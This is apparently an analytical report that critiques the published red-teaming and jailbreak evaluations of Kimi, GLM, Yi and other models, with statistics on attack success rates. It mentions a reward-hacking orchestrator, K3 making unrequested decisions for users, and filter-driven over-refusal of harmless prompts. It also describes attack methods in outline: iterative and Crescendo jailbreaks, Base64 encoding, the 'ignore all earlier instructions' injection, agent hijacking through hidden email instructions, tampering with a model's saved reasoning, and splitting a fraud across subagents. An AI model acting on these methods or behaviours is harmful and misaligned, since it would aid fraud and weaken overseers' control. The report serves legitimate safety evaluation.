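
Base64 appears in the results but not in the list of enabled strategies. This is probably a slip, but it makes the description of the settings a little less reliable. The report also omits the attack model that Promptfoo used and the number of rewrites it was allowed.

Moonshot AI compared K2's safety with that of three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen3. It also compared K2's coding and reasoning with closed models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, but left these out of the safety test. In the coding and reasoning comparisons, it ran every model in non-thinking mode. The safety test cannot have followed this rule throughout, because R1 always reasons before it answers.

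### How many prompts are behind each percentage

Moonshot AI generated three English attack prompts for each combination of plugin and strategy, and three more in Chinese if a preliminary test showed that the combination worked in both languages. It does not report the total number of prompts, but the eleven Criminal plugins should give 11 × 3 × 2 = 66 per strategy, and the published rates fit that number. For example, K2's rate of 57.57 per cent under iterative jailbreak is 38 out of 66.

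The same arithmetic gives a less exact fit elsewhere. The last column below shows the number of prompts that best fits the rates for Base64, iterative jailbreak and Crescendo.

| Group | Plugins | Prompts if all ran in both languages | Prompts that fit the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 54 | 51 |
| Criminal | 11 | 66 | 66 |
| Misinformation | 11 | 66 | 63 |
| Privacy | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Security | 11 | 66 | 41 |

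One English-only plugin would explain the Harmful group's total, since eight plugins with six prompts each and one with three make 51. It would also explain the Misinformation total. It can't fully explain the Security total, because 41 is not a multiple of three, so either at least one prompt must have been dropped or some plugin must have produced a different number of prompts.

Other rows imply more prompts than the stated settings allow. K2's rate for Harmful prompts under prompt injection, 93.14 per cent, corresponds to 95 out of 102 prompts, twice the usual 51. DeepSeek-V3's rate for Criminal prompts under the Basic strategy, 99.62 per cent, corresponds to 263 out of 264, four times the usual 66. Moonshot AI may have run the Basic prompts again alongside each of the other four strategies and pooled the results, but it does not say so.

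K2's rate for Misinformation under iterative jailbreak, 63.97 per cent, fits neither likely total, since 40 out of 63 would be 63.49 and 42 out of 66 would be 63.64. It could be a typing error. These discrepancies are too small to change the general picture, but a table of raw counts would have removed them.

The samples are small, so the percentages are imprecise. For 38 passes out of 66, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 69 per cent. Qwen3 passed 35 of the 66 prompts, or 53.03 per cent. A difference of three prompts could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show which of the two models is safer here. DeepSeek-V3 passed only 14, or 21.21 per cent, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

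Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 66 prompts as independent. Six prompts from the illegal drugs plugin are probably similar, and a model that resists one may well resist the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With *m* = 6 and an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5, and the 66 prompts provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The interval for K2 then widens to about 39 to 76 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3 would still be clearly behind.

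Moonshot AI says it used three different prompts because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. But to measure that variation, the engineers would have had to send the same prompt several times, as a patient attacker would.

### Whether K2 does well on complex attacks

Moonshot AI claims that K2, without any optimisation for the test, had a "relatively higher" passing rate than its rivals in some complex cases, such as the Harmful group under iterative jailbreak. The table gives the passing rates for that strategy in all five groups.

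| Group, iterative jailbreak | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92.16 | 66.67 | 72.55 | 74.51 |
| Criminal | 57.57 | 21.21 | 25.76 | 53.03 |
| Misinformation | 63.97 | 53.97 | 84.13 | 69.84 |
| Privacy | 76.67 | 100 | 93.33 | 96.67 |
| Security | 43.90 | 60.97 | 43.90 | 78.04 |

The claim is accurate as worded, but the example is K2's best result. K2 leads in the Harmful and Criminal groups, comes third in Misinformation, is last in Privacy, and ties for last in Security.

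In the Harmful group, K2 passed 47 of 51 prompts and Qwen3 passed 38. If the two models were equally resistant and the prompts independent, a gap this large would appear about 3 times in 100. That is fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but weaker evidence if the comparison is the most favourable of many. With the correction for similar prompts, the gap would no longer be distinguishable from chance. The evidence for K2's lead over the two DeepSeek models in the Criminal group is much stronger.

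K2's weakest results are also hard to dismiss. In the Privacy group, K2 failed 7 of 30 prompts and DeepSeek-V3 failed none, a gap that would occur by chance in about 1 of 100 such comparisons. In Security, K2 passed 18 of 41 prompts and Qwen3 passed 32.

A simple average over the five groups gives a fairer overall ranking than any single row. It counts each group equally, although the groups differ in size.

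| Average passing rate | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 94.6 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Base64 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt injection | 88.7 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 66.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Crescendo | 74.3 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 83.5 |

Qwen3 has the highest average for every strategy except prompt injection, where DeepSeek-V3 leads. K2 is second or third throughout. Moonshot AI singles out Crescendo for its effectiveness, but iterative jailbreak lowered all four models' averages more.

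The report gives no results by plugin, which makes the Criminal failures hard to interpret. That group includes copyright violations as well as violent crime and child exploitation. K2 failed 28 of the group's 66 prompts under iterative jailbreak. If the plugins for copyright and intellectual property had six prompts each, they account for at most 12 of these failures, and at least 16 concerned other crimes.

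Results by language are also missing. Half of the Criminal prompts were presumably in Chinese. K2's 38 passes could be 19 in each language or 33 in one and 5 in the other, and a user would want to know which.

### Traces of K2's training in the results

K2's strengths are roughly what one would expect from its training. The human-written seed prompts covered risks such as violence and fraud. These belong mostly to the Harmful and Criminal groups, where K2 leads under iterative jailbreak. Moonshot AI does not mention privacy or prompt extraction among its examples, and K2 does badly in those groups.

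The attack strategy also matters, because K2's training loop closely resembles an iterative jailbreak. Although Moonshot AI did not tune K2 for this test, it prepared the model for that strategy more than for the other four.

Crescendo introduces the request gradually over a conversation. K2's passing rate in the Harmful group falls from 92.16 per cent under iterative jailbreak to 64.71 per cent under Crescendo, where it ties with DeepSeek-V3 for last place. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 both do better under Crescendo than under iterative jailbreak in this group. Training with an attack loop that sends one prompt at a time would leave K2 with this weakness, though the report doesn't rule out longer conversations in training.

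This explanation came after the results and could be wrong. K2 does fairly well against Crescendo in the Criminal group, with 56.06 per cent to Qwen3's 59.09. Moonshot AI gives figures only for the finished model, so the results don't show how much the attack loop achieved.

### Passes that say little about safety

A high passing rate can mean that the model recognised an attack and refused, or that rewriting had made the prompt harmless. Moonshot AI gives such harmless rewrites as a reason elaborate attack strategies are sometimes less effective than plain prompts.

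The effect on the rates could be large. If 10 of the 66 Criminal prompts had become harmless under iterative jailbreak, K2 would have passed all 10 without resisting an attack. It would have passed 28 of the other 56, or 50 per cent.

The problem may also favour resistant models. An attack that succeeds immediately needs no rewriting, but a model that keeps refusing receives repeated rewrites, each perhaps further from the original request. Some of its later passes may therefore be answers to harmless questions.

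The number of rewrites also matters because a passing rate is hard to interpret without the limit on attempts. If every rewrite had the same independent chance of success, and 10 rewrites left K2 with a passing rate of 57.6 per cent, 20 would leave it with about 33 per cent.

The Base64 results are ambiguous in the same way. Moonshot AI notes that passing rates under Base64 were generally close to 100 per cent and concludes that encoding had little effect on the models' robustness. In the Security category, however, K2 passed 82.93 per cent of encoded prompts and only 77.84 per cent of plain ones. Encoding seems to have weakened some of the attacks. A model that fails to decode the request for a bank email cannot write the email, so it passes even if it would have complied with the plain request.

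Prompt injection may also make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request. In the Harmful group, DeepSeek-V3 passed 90.45 per cent of Basic prompts and all of the injected ones. An order to ignore all earlier instructions is a familiar sign of an attack, so a model may refuse because of that order even if it would have answered the request on its own.

None of the 25 rows measures needless refusals, so a model that refused every request would do very well in this test.

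### The judgement of human reviewers

Promptfoo analysed the answers automatically, and Moonshot AI also had people review them over several rounds. It assigned each test set to a single reviewer to keep the standard consistent within the set. Moonshot AI acknowledges that the results are still somewhat subjective.

How much this arrangement helps depends on what a "test set" is. If one person judged all four models' answers to the Criminal prompts, a strict reviewer would have lowered every model's score but left the ranking mostly unchanged. If each model's answers formed a separate set, K2 could have had a lenient reviewer and Qwen3 a strict one. The report doesn't specify which method Moonshot AI used, or whether reviewers knew which model had written an answer. Since they presumably worked for K2's developer, hiding the models' names would have been a sensible precaution.

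With only one reviewer, Moonshot AI also could not measure how often reviewers would disagree. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed, and Promptfoo's results are unlikely to be much easier to judge. Changing three verdicts would erase K2's lead over Qwen3 in the Criminal group. If a second person had judged even a tenth of the answers, Moonshot AI could have published a rate of agreement.

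### Tests for agents on a model without tools

Several plugins check for misuse of tools or connected data. One tries to extract personal data from a database, and another tries to find out which tools a model can use. Moonshot AI warns that such tests suit agents better than a language model on its own and may have limited relevance here.

This probably explains some of the perfect scores. All four models passed every Basic and Base64 prompt in the Privacy group. A chatbot with no customer database has no customer records to leak, so it may pass by saying little more than that. In its seven failures under iterative jailbreak, K2 may even have made up records, which a reviewer might reasonably mark as exposing personal data.

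The caveat is fair, but it reveals a large gap in the evaluation. Moonshot AI presents K2 as a model for agentic work, and K2's training data drew on more than 3,000 real tool specifications and over 20,000 synthetic ones. The report's main results include tests in which K2 handles customer service for shops and airlines. A tester could have given K2 the same kind of simulated customer database and tried to make it reveal someone's address.

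Tools also make ordinary misuse worse. K2 can write the fraudulent bank email in a chat, and it could also send it if given access to a mail account and a list of addresses. The published passing rates cover only the text K2 writes.

### From the results back to training

Moonshot AI does not describe using the Promptfoo results to train K2 further, for example by retraining it on the attacks that succeeded. The test appears at the end of the report's evaluation section, after the account of post-training.

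The results would have been useful for that purpose because they show two weak areas, Security and long conversations, and the failed tests include the exact prompts that the model failed on. The engineers could have used some of these prompts as new seeds in the training loop and kept the rest for a second test. They may have done this for a later model without reporting it.

The report's list of limitations also omits these weaknesses, including K2's failure on more than 4 in 10 Criminal prompts under iterative jailbreak. The list covers excessively long output on hard reasoning tasks, poorer results when a user enables tools unnecessarily, and difficulty with building whole software projects in one go, and the report promises work on these problems.

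### Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* describes a model that Moonshot AI built by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The model can read images and video and divide a job among several copies of itself. The abstract, the introduction and the sections on these new abilities do not mention attack prompts, jailbreaks or safety tests.

The absence of red-teaming from the new model's headline features does not show that Moonshot AI dropped the work. The abstract and introduction of the K2 report do not mention red-teaming either, although the report later devotes a passage on training and an evaluation to it. Moonshot AI's description of the attack loop is also so short that a similar one could easily fit into an account of post-training.

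K2's passing rates do not carry over to K2.5, because K2.5 starts from the base version of K2, which predates the post-training in which K2 learned to refuse requests. Even if Moonshot AI reused the old attack prompts and rewards, K2.5 would still have had to learn to refuse again.

Attackers could also use images, which the Promptfoo test did not cover. For example, they could photograph a handwritten request for a bank email and ask K2.5 to do what the note says. Moonshot AI used only text in SFT and found that this was enough to activate K2.5's visual skills. Refusals learned from text might carry over to images in the same way. The company also measured transfer from images to text, but for ordinary ability rather than refusals. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in text, rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent. Sending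 the same attack prompts once as text and once as images would show whether refusals transfer too.

Agent Swarm, the system for dividing up work, is difficult to test for a different reason. A main agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts and hands them to subagents that work in parallel. A fraud could be divided so that no subagent sees anything obviously wrong. One might collect examples of bank notices, another write a polite message about a security update, and a third build a login page. Only the orchestrator has the whole plan, so a test of single prompts and answers would miss its decision to carry out that plan.

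The reward for training the orchestrator has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*_parallel + λ₂ × *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The first part of the orchestrator's reward is for creating subagents, the second is for subtasks that the subagents complete, and the third is for the quality of the final result. Moonshot AI introduced the second part to stop a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator created many subagents without dividing the work sensibly.

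None of the three parts of the reward is explicitly about safety, though the third could include it for some tasks. The second could discourage refusals, because if a subagent declines to build the fake login page, its subtask presumably counts as unfinished and the orchestrator loses reward. Moonshot AI reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which removes this pressure by the end, and it may not have trained the orchestrator on harmful tasks. But if it did red-team K2.5, giving whole harmful jobs to Agent Swarm would have been a good place to start.

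### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's next major report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time. Its abstract describes evaluations of coding, agentic work, knowledge, reasoning and vision. It doesn't mention safety, but K2's abstract didn't either.

Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*, give the report's length as 47 pages and list an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities. The newsletter arxiviq, in its own *Kimi K3*, gives some of the results, including that K3 failed to produce a working exploit in 75 per cent of one set of test cases. Such an evaluation measures whether a model can attack a computer system, not whether it refuses to help a criminal, so it can't replace the Promptfoo test.

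Neither summary mentions red-teaming for ordinary harmful content, which suggests that it is not a prominent part of the K3 report. The report may still cover it, because both summaries concentrate on the model's architecture and abilities, and a similar summary of the K2 report could easily have left out its safety evaluation.

Moonshot AI's shorter publications about K3 contain no red-teaming results. The model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on 45 benchmarks. One of them, the company's own Kimi Code Bench 2.0, includes tasks related to cybersecurity and safety, and a footnote reports how often rival models refused them. Out of 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Claude Fable 5 refused 1, and its service passed another 13 to a fallback.

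The footnote gives no count for K3, and the model card's only refusal figures are for other companies' models. Moonshot AI presents these refusals as context for the rivals' coding scores, and they may have been excessive if the tasks were legitimate defensive work.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes the model's behaviour more frankly than the K2 report did. It warns that K3 may show "excessive proactiveness" by making unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. The company advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt. Such behaviour is a risk even when nobody intends harm, and a red team could test for it by giving K3 ambiguous instructions and access to a mail account or a customer database.

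K3's design would also require a larger test than K2's. Moonshot AI trained the model at three levels of reasoning effort in three broad areas (general, agentic and coding). According to Diogenes, this produced nine expert models, which were then used to train the final one. A request for a fake bank login page may look like a coding task. If the company gave safety training only to the general experts, K3 could have learned to handle that request from an expert without it. Testers would need to vary both the subject and the effort level, since a model that refuses after long reasoning might not refuse after short reasoning.

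The record of K3's earlier reasoning could be another weak point. In a long conversation, the developer's program is supposed to send back everything K3 has written, including its private reasoning. A hostile user could alter that record so that K3 appears to have already decided to write the fraudulent email. The launch post says that K3's output can become highly unstable if earlier reasoning is missing or if the conversation began with another model, but it does not report a test with deliberately altered reasoning.

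## What outside testers found

Outside testers have attacked models from all four families, and their results do not show that developers who describe red-teaming more fully build more resistant models. In the only test found that covers all four, a model from 01.AI had the highest average score, though 01.AI's account of attacks is one sentence long. Most other outside tests used newer models than those whose red-teaming the developers describe.

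### One test of all four families

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, each 3 to 10 turns long. To create the conversations, people attacked GPT-4, Doubao or Zhipu's ChatGLM with seven methods, including role-play, false arguments and gradual changes of topic. The 19 models then answered the same questions, but with the original assistant's replies in the conversation history instead of their own. The attackers therefore couldn't adapt to the model being tested, and a model that would have refused in the second turn still had to respond to the fifth.

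GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each reply from 1 to 10 on three abilities: identifying a danger, handling it safely and staying consistent under pressure. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for six kinds of harm.

| Model | Identifying | Handling | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | 7.47 | 7.98 | 7.45 | 7.63 |
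| GLM4-9B-Chat | 7.44 | 7.99 | 7.43 | 7.62 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 7.25 | 7.77 | 7.30 | 7.44 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 7.22 | 7.82 | 7.28 | 7.44 |
| InternLM2-20B, SFT version | 7.21 | 7.75 | 7.23 | 7.40 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 7.09 | 7.68 | 7.35 | 7.37 |

Yi-34B-Chat and GLM4-9B-Chat have the two highest averages of the 18 models with scores in both languages. But the averages range only from 7.21 to 7.63, and the model that judged the conversations was already old in 2025. Five human experts checked 100 of the conversations and agreed with its evaluations more than 80 per cent of the time, so its errors could still be much larger than the gaps in the table.

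The two lowest rows are weak evidence about the methods described in earlier sections. Moonshot-v1 predates Kimi K2, the first model for which Moonshot AI described its attack loop. The InternLM2 version is the one from before RLHF, so the three rounds of repairs to the reward model had not affected it.

Cao and colleagues also calculated attack success rates, counting an attack as successful if the score fell below seven. By this measure Baichuan2-7B-Chat, from another Chinese developer, was the weakest model, with a rate of 69.6 per cent, and ChatGPT-4o was the strongest. Yet Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the higher average of the same scores, 7.44 to ChatGPT-4o's 7.33. A model can have a high average even if many of its conversations fall just short of the threshold.

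The *PsyLite* researchers tested a later InternLM model, InternLM2.5-7B-chat, and the counselling model they built from it on 249 jailbreak samples from the same benchmark, SafeDialBench. According to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), InternLM2.5 scored 8.72 out of 10 and the counselling model scored 8.93. Both scores are higher than any average in Cao and colleagues' results, but that may not mean much, because the researchers used only a small part of the dataset and scored the responses with DeepSeek-R1 and a manual review.

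We found no comparable outside attack test of Intern-S1 or Yi-Lightning, so the available evidence on these two families is about models that their developers have since replaced.

### GLM-5.1 and a set of Korean attacks

The Korean company SK Telecom compared GLM-5.1 with its own new model, A.X K2. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean attack prompts, written by company annotators or collected at an internal red-teaming event. About 78 per cent are conversations that build towards a harmful request over several exchanges. The median length is six messages and the longest conversation has 78. GPT-5 used a fixed rubric to judge each response as a successful or failed attack.

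The table gives attack success rates, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for comparison. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Kind of harm | Prompts | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1, thinking | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 58 | 72.4 | 34.5 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| Malicious use | 57 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Unfair representation | 30 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
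| Information and safety violations | 28 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Misinformation and manipulation | 51 | 49.0 | 39.2 | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| Overall | 224 | 66.1 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 21.0 |

SK Telecom has an interest in the outcome, since it sells a rival to GLM-5.1 and wrote the test itself. Its model, A.X K2, had the lowest rate with thinking off, at 12.1 per cent. With thinking on, its rate was 33.9 per cent, the second lowest after Qwen3.5. The company trains A.X K2 on red-teaming prompts but doesn't say whether they come from the same source as the test prompts. If they do, A.X K2 had an advantage over both outside models.

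This conflict of interest doesn't explain the gap between GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, because SK Telecom made neither. With thinking off, 148 of the 224 Korean attacks succeeded against GLM-5.1 and 49 against Qwen3.5. With thinking on, 91 succeeded against GLM-5.1 and 47 against Qwen3.5. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance, even allowing for similarity among the prompts, so GLM-5.1 was clearly more vulnerable to these attacks.

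GLM-5.1 understands Korean well enough to score 76.5 per cent on KMMLU-Pro, a Korean knowledge test, ahead of Kimi K2.6 and not far behind A.X K2. A likelier explanation than poor comprehension is that its safety training covered Korean less well than its general training did. Zhipu had aligned the earlier GLM-4 mainly for Chinese and English. Equivalent attacks in Chinese would test this explanation, but SK Telecom did not run any.

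GLM-5.1 did worst on unfair representation in both modes. This is weak evidence because it rests on only 30 prompts, but it agrees with Zhipu's own SafetyBench results, where unfairness and bias was the lowest-scoring category for GLM-4 and GLM-4.5.

Turning thinking on lowered the success rate of attacks on GLM-5.1 by 25.5 points, hardly changed it for Qwen3.5 and raised it by 21.8 points for A.X K2. SK Telecom suggests that the effect depends on how a model's safety behaviour is divided between its reasoning and its final answer. Reporting a single attack success rate for GLM-5.1 without specifying whether thinking was on would be misleading.

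SK Telecom's scoring rules also affect the rates. A response that fails the rubric's instruction-following check counts as a failed attack, so a model that follows instructions poorly can look safe. If a model returns nothing, the attack counts as a success, though the company says this happened in few cases.

### Other tests of GLM models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the next version more favourably, but tested a much narrower range of requests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The jailbreak tests covered only cyberattacks and sensitive biology, so they don't directly measure how the model handles hate speech or fraud.

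CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on its 30 cyber requests and reported results for the one that worked best against each model, which is the one a determined attacker would use. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, so testers who count only refusals would miss part of the effect.

In an agent-hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind in a simulated workspace, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

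CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with thinking set to maximum, and warns that results through Zhipu's service might differ. CAISI's tests and SK Telecom's differ in version, language, subject and number of turns, so the two verdicts do not contradict each other.

The networking company Cisco attacked eight open-weight models, including the older and smaller GLM-4.5-Air, and found vulnerabilities in all of them (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*). Cisco reported that attacks over several turns succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts. Success rates ranged from 25.86 per cent against Google's Gemma 3 1B to more than 92 per cent against the weakest model, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Gemma 3 1B was by far the smallest of the eight, and a low rate can reflect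 a model's limited ability to help anyone, including an attacker. Cisco sells AI security products, including the automated platform it used for the attacks.

### A vendor's test of Kimi K2

Kimi K2 has the fullest published account of red-teaming of any model in the four families. On 17 July 2025, six days after the model became available, the security company SplxAI published a test in which it performed very poorly.

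SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) compares K2 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one rewritten by SplxAI's own "Prompt Hardening" product.

| System prompt | K2, security | K2, safety | Claude, security | Claude, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 4.47 | 34.63 | 39.72 |
| Basic | 44.56 | 65.08 | 67.98 | 99.20 |
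| Hardened | 59.52 | 82.70 | 83.69 | 98.77 |

SplxAI does not state how many prompts it used, who or what judged the answers, or how it distinguishes "security" from "safety". It also had a product to sell, and the results make the product look necessary. But an ordinary system prompt accounts for 43 of the 58 points that K2 gained in security.

One of SplxAI's headline claims is that Claude with no prompt did better than the hardened K2 on safety, but by its own figures Claude scored 39.72 and K2 scored 82.70.

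Moonshot AI's own test gave K2 average passing rates between 67 and 96 per cent, depending on the attack strategy. SplxAI gave the same model a security score of 1.55 per cent, which suggests that its test measured something quite different. The results on a third measure, "business alignment", support this. K2 and Claude both scored zero on it without a system prompt, presumably because no business had been specified. SplxAI's test gives some evidence that K2 was weaker than Claude under the same conditions, but the absolute scores are close to meaningless without the prompts.

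### Kimi K2.6 under disguised requests

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, included a later model, Kimi K2.6, in its October 2026 test of eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent the requests first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Each attack was a single prompt, and the published results cover 11 attacks.

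The overall share of unsafe answers from the eight models rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent for disguised ones, but it fell for K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

Maple and colleagues do not claim that K2.6 is robust, although it appeared to become safer under attack. K2.6 may have failed to understand some of the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand some of its answers. K2.6 may also have refused because it recognised the disguise, rather than because the request was harmful. If so, it might also refuse harmless requests in the same form. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

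The judge was a group of language models. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 859 answers and found that it passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. At these rates, the judge would have marked at least 37.9 per cent of all answers as unsafe, even if every answer had been safe. The actual shares were 11.08 and 18.65 per cent. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than average, since many answers in the full test must have been plain refusals. The judge's error rate on the full benchmark is therefore unknown, and readers cannot use it to correct K2.6's result.

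The baseline for K2.6 also rests on only 264 answers to plain requests. If its rate was near the average of 11 per cent, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, so a fall of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Each model's results by type of attack would be more informative, but MLCommons is withholding them until it can publish them with margins of error. Role-play and templates were the most effective techniques, drawing unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for encoding tricks and several other techniques. Role-play is also one of the disguises in K2's training loop, so a low rate for K2.6 on role-play alone would be a hint that such training works and carries over to later models.

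### Kimi K3 with and without a filter

Agarwal (2026) tested K3 for *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* two weeks after Moonshot AI released the weights. Agarwal published the audit independently under the name Anzen Research, with public logs for most of the work. The audit cites an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published in April 2026.

Agarwal tested jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, which scores how much harmful help a model gives, not only whether it refuses. Lower scores are safer. K3 scored 0.048 on 313 prompts, compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o, 0.032 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agarwal concludes that K3 is not an outlier in either direction, which seems fair.

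Agarwal ran K3 in two configurations but does not say which one produced this score. The first was Moonshot AI's service, with reasoning on and a filter that could block a request before K3 answered. The second was the official weights hosted by another company, Together AI, with reasoning off and no such filter. Other results from the audit show that the configuration matters a great deal.

| Measure | Moonshot AI's service | Weights without the filter |
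|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade someone towards a clearly harmful end | 0% | 58% |

The first two rows come from XSTest, which contains both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and similar prompts that are unsafe. Without the filter, K3 refused few of the harmless prompts, so the test shows little sign that training made it refuse too much.

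Moonshot AI's service refused about 12 more of every 100 unsafe prompts and 66 more of every 100 harmless ones. Agarwal attributes the harmless refusals to the filter because most of those prompts got an empty reply. This is good evidence for the first row. The persuasion result is harder to interpret because reasoning and the filter changed together. Testing the weights with reasoning on would help separate the two effects.

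The XSTest figures need checking, because an appendix lists 44.2 for unsafe prompts and 98.0 for safe ones without explaining how these relate to the figures in the text. The general finding, that K3 refuses less when downloaded than when served by Moonshot AI, is more reliable than the exact percentages. If the StrongREJECT run used Moonshot AI's service, the service's filter may also have contributed to K3's good score.

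### Why the results cannot rank the developers' methods

K3's 0.048 and GLM-5.1's 66.1 per cent can't be used to compare Moonshot AI's attack loop with Zhipu's human red team. The first figure measures the average harmfulness of answers to one set of prompts, and the second measures the share of Korean attacks that succeeded, most of them spread over several turns. Neither developer has said that it used the method it described for an earlier model on these models.

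Of the tested models, only Yi-34B-Chat, GLM4-9B-Chat and Kimi K2 come with a description of red-teaming that covers, or probably covers, them. Yi and GLM scored almost the same in Cao and colleagues' test, which did not include K2. SplxAI tested K2 but neither of the others. No outside test found for this report compares all three.

Studies also define a successful attack differently, which is partly why Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published attack success rates. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, some require a real attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. Agarwal counts an empty reply as a refusal, while SK Telecom counts it as a successful attack.

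The ranking also depends on the form of the attack, so using one judge and one definition would not settle it. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two. A developer whose red team works mainly on single prompts could therefore look better or worse than its rivals depending on which test a reader sees.

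Suppose someone tested all four developers' current models with the same prompts, judge and settings, and the developers' ranking by resistance to attack exactly matched their ranking by how much they disclosed. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about one time in 24. The match could also arise because a company with more money does more safety work of every kind and writes longer reports, in which case the red-teaming it described might have contributed very little.

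To measure the effect of red-teaming, a tester needs two versions of the same model that differ only in whether the red-teaming findings were used in training. Ge and colleagues at Meta came close by measuring their model before and after each round. No outside study found for this report makes such a comparison for any of the four families. Comparing successive models isn't enough, because other things may have changed between them. With thinking turned off, the attack success rate fell from 59.4 per cent for SK Telecom's A.X K1 to 12.1 per cent for A.X K2, but the company had also changed the model's size, its pre-training data and much of its post-training.

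A tester would need about 350 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 40 to 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Sending the same prompts to both versions would usually reduce that number. Getting the version without the red-team data is harder, because a developer would have to train it specially or keep it from an earlier stage, and then release it.
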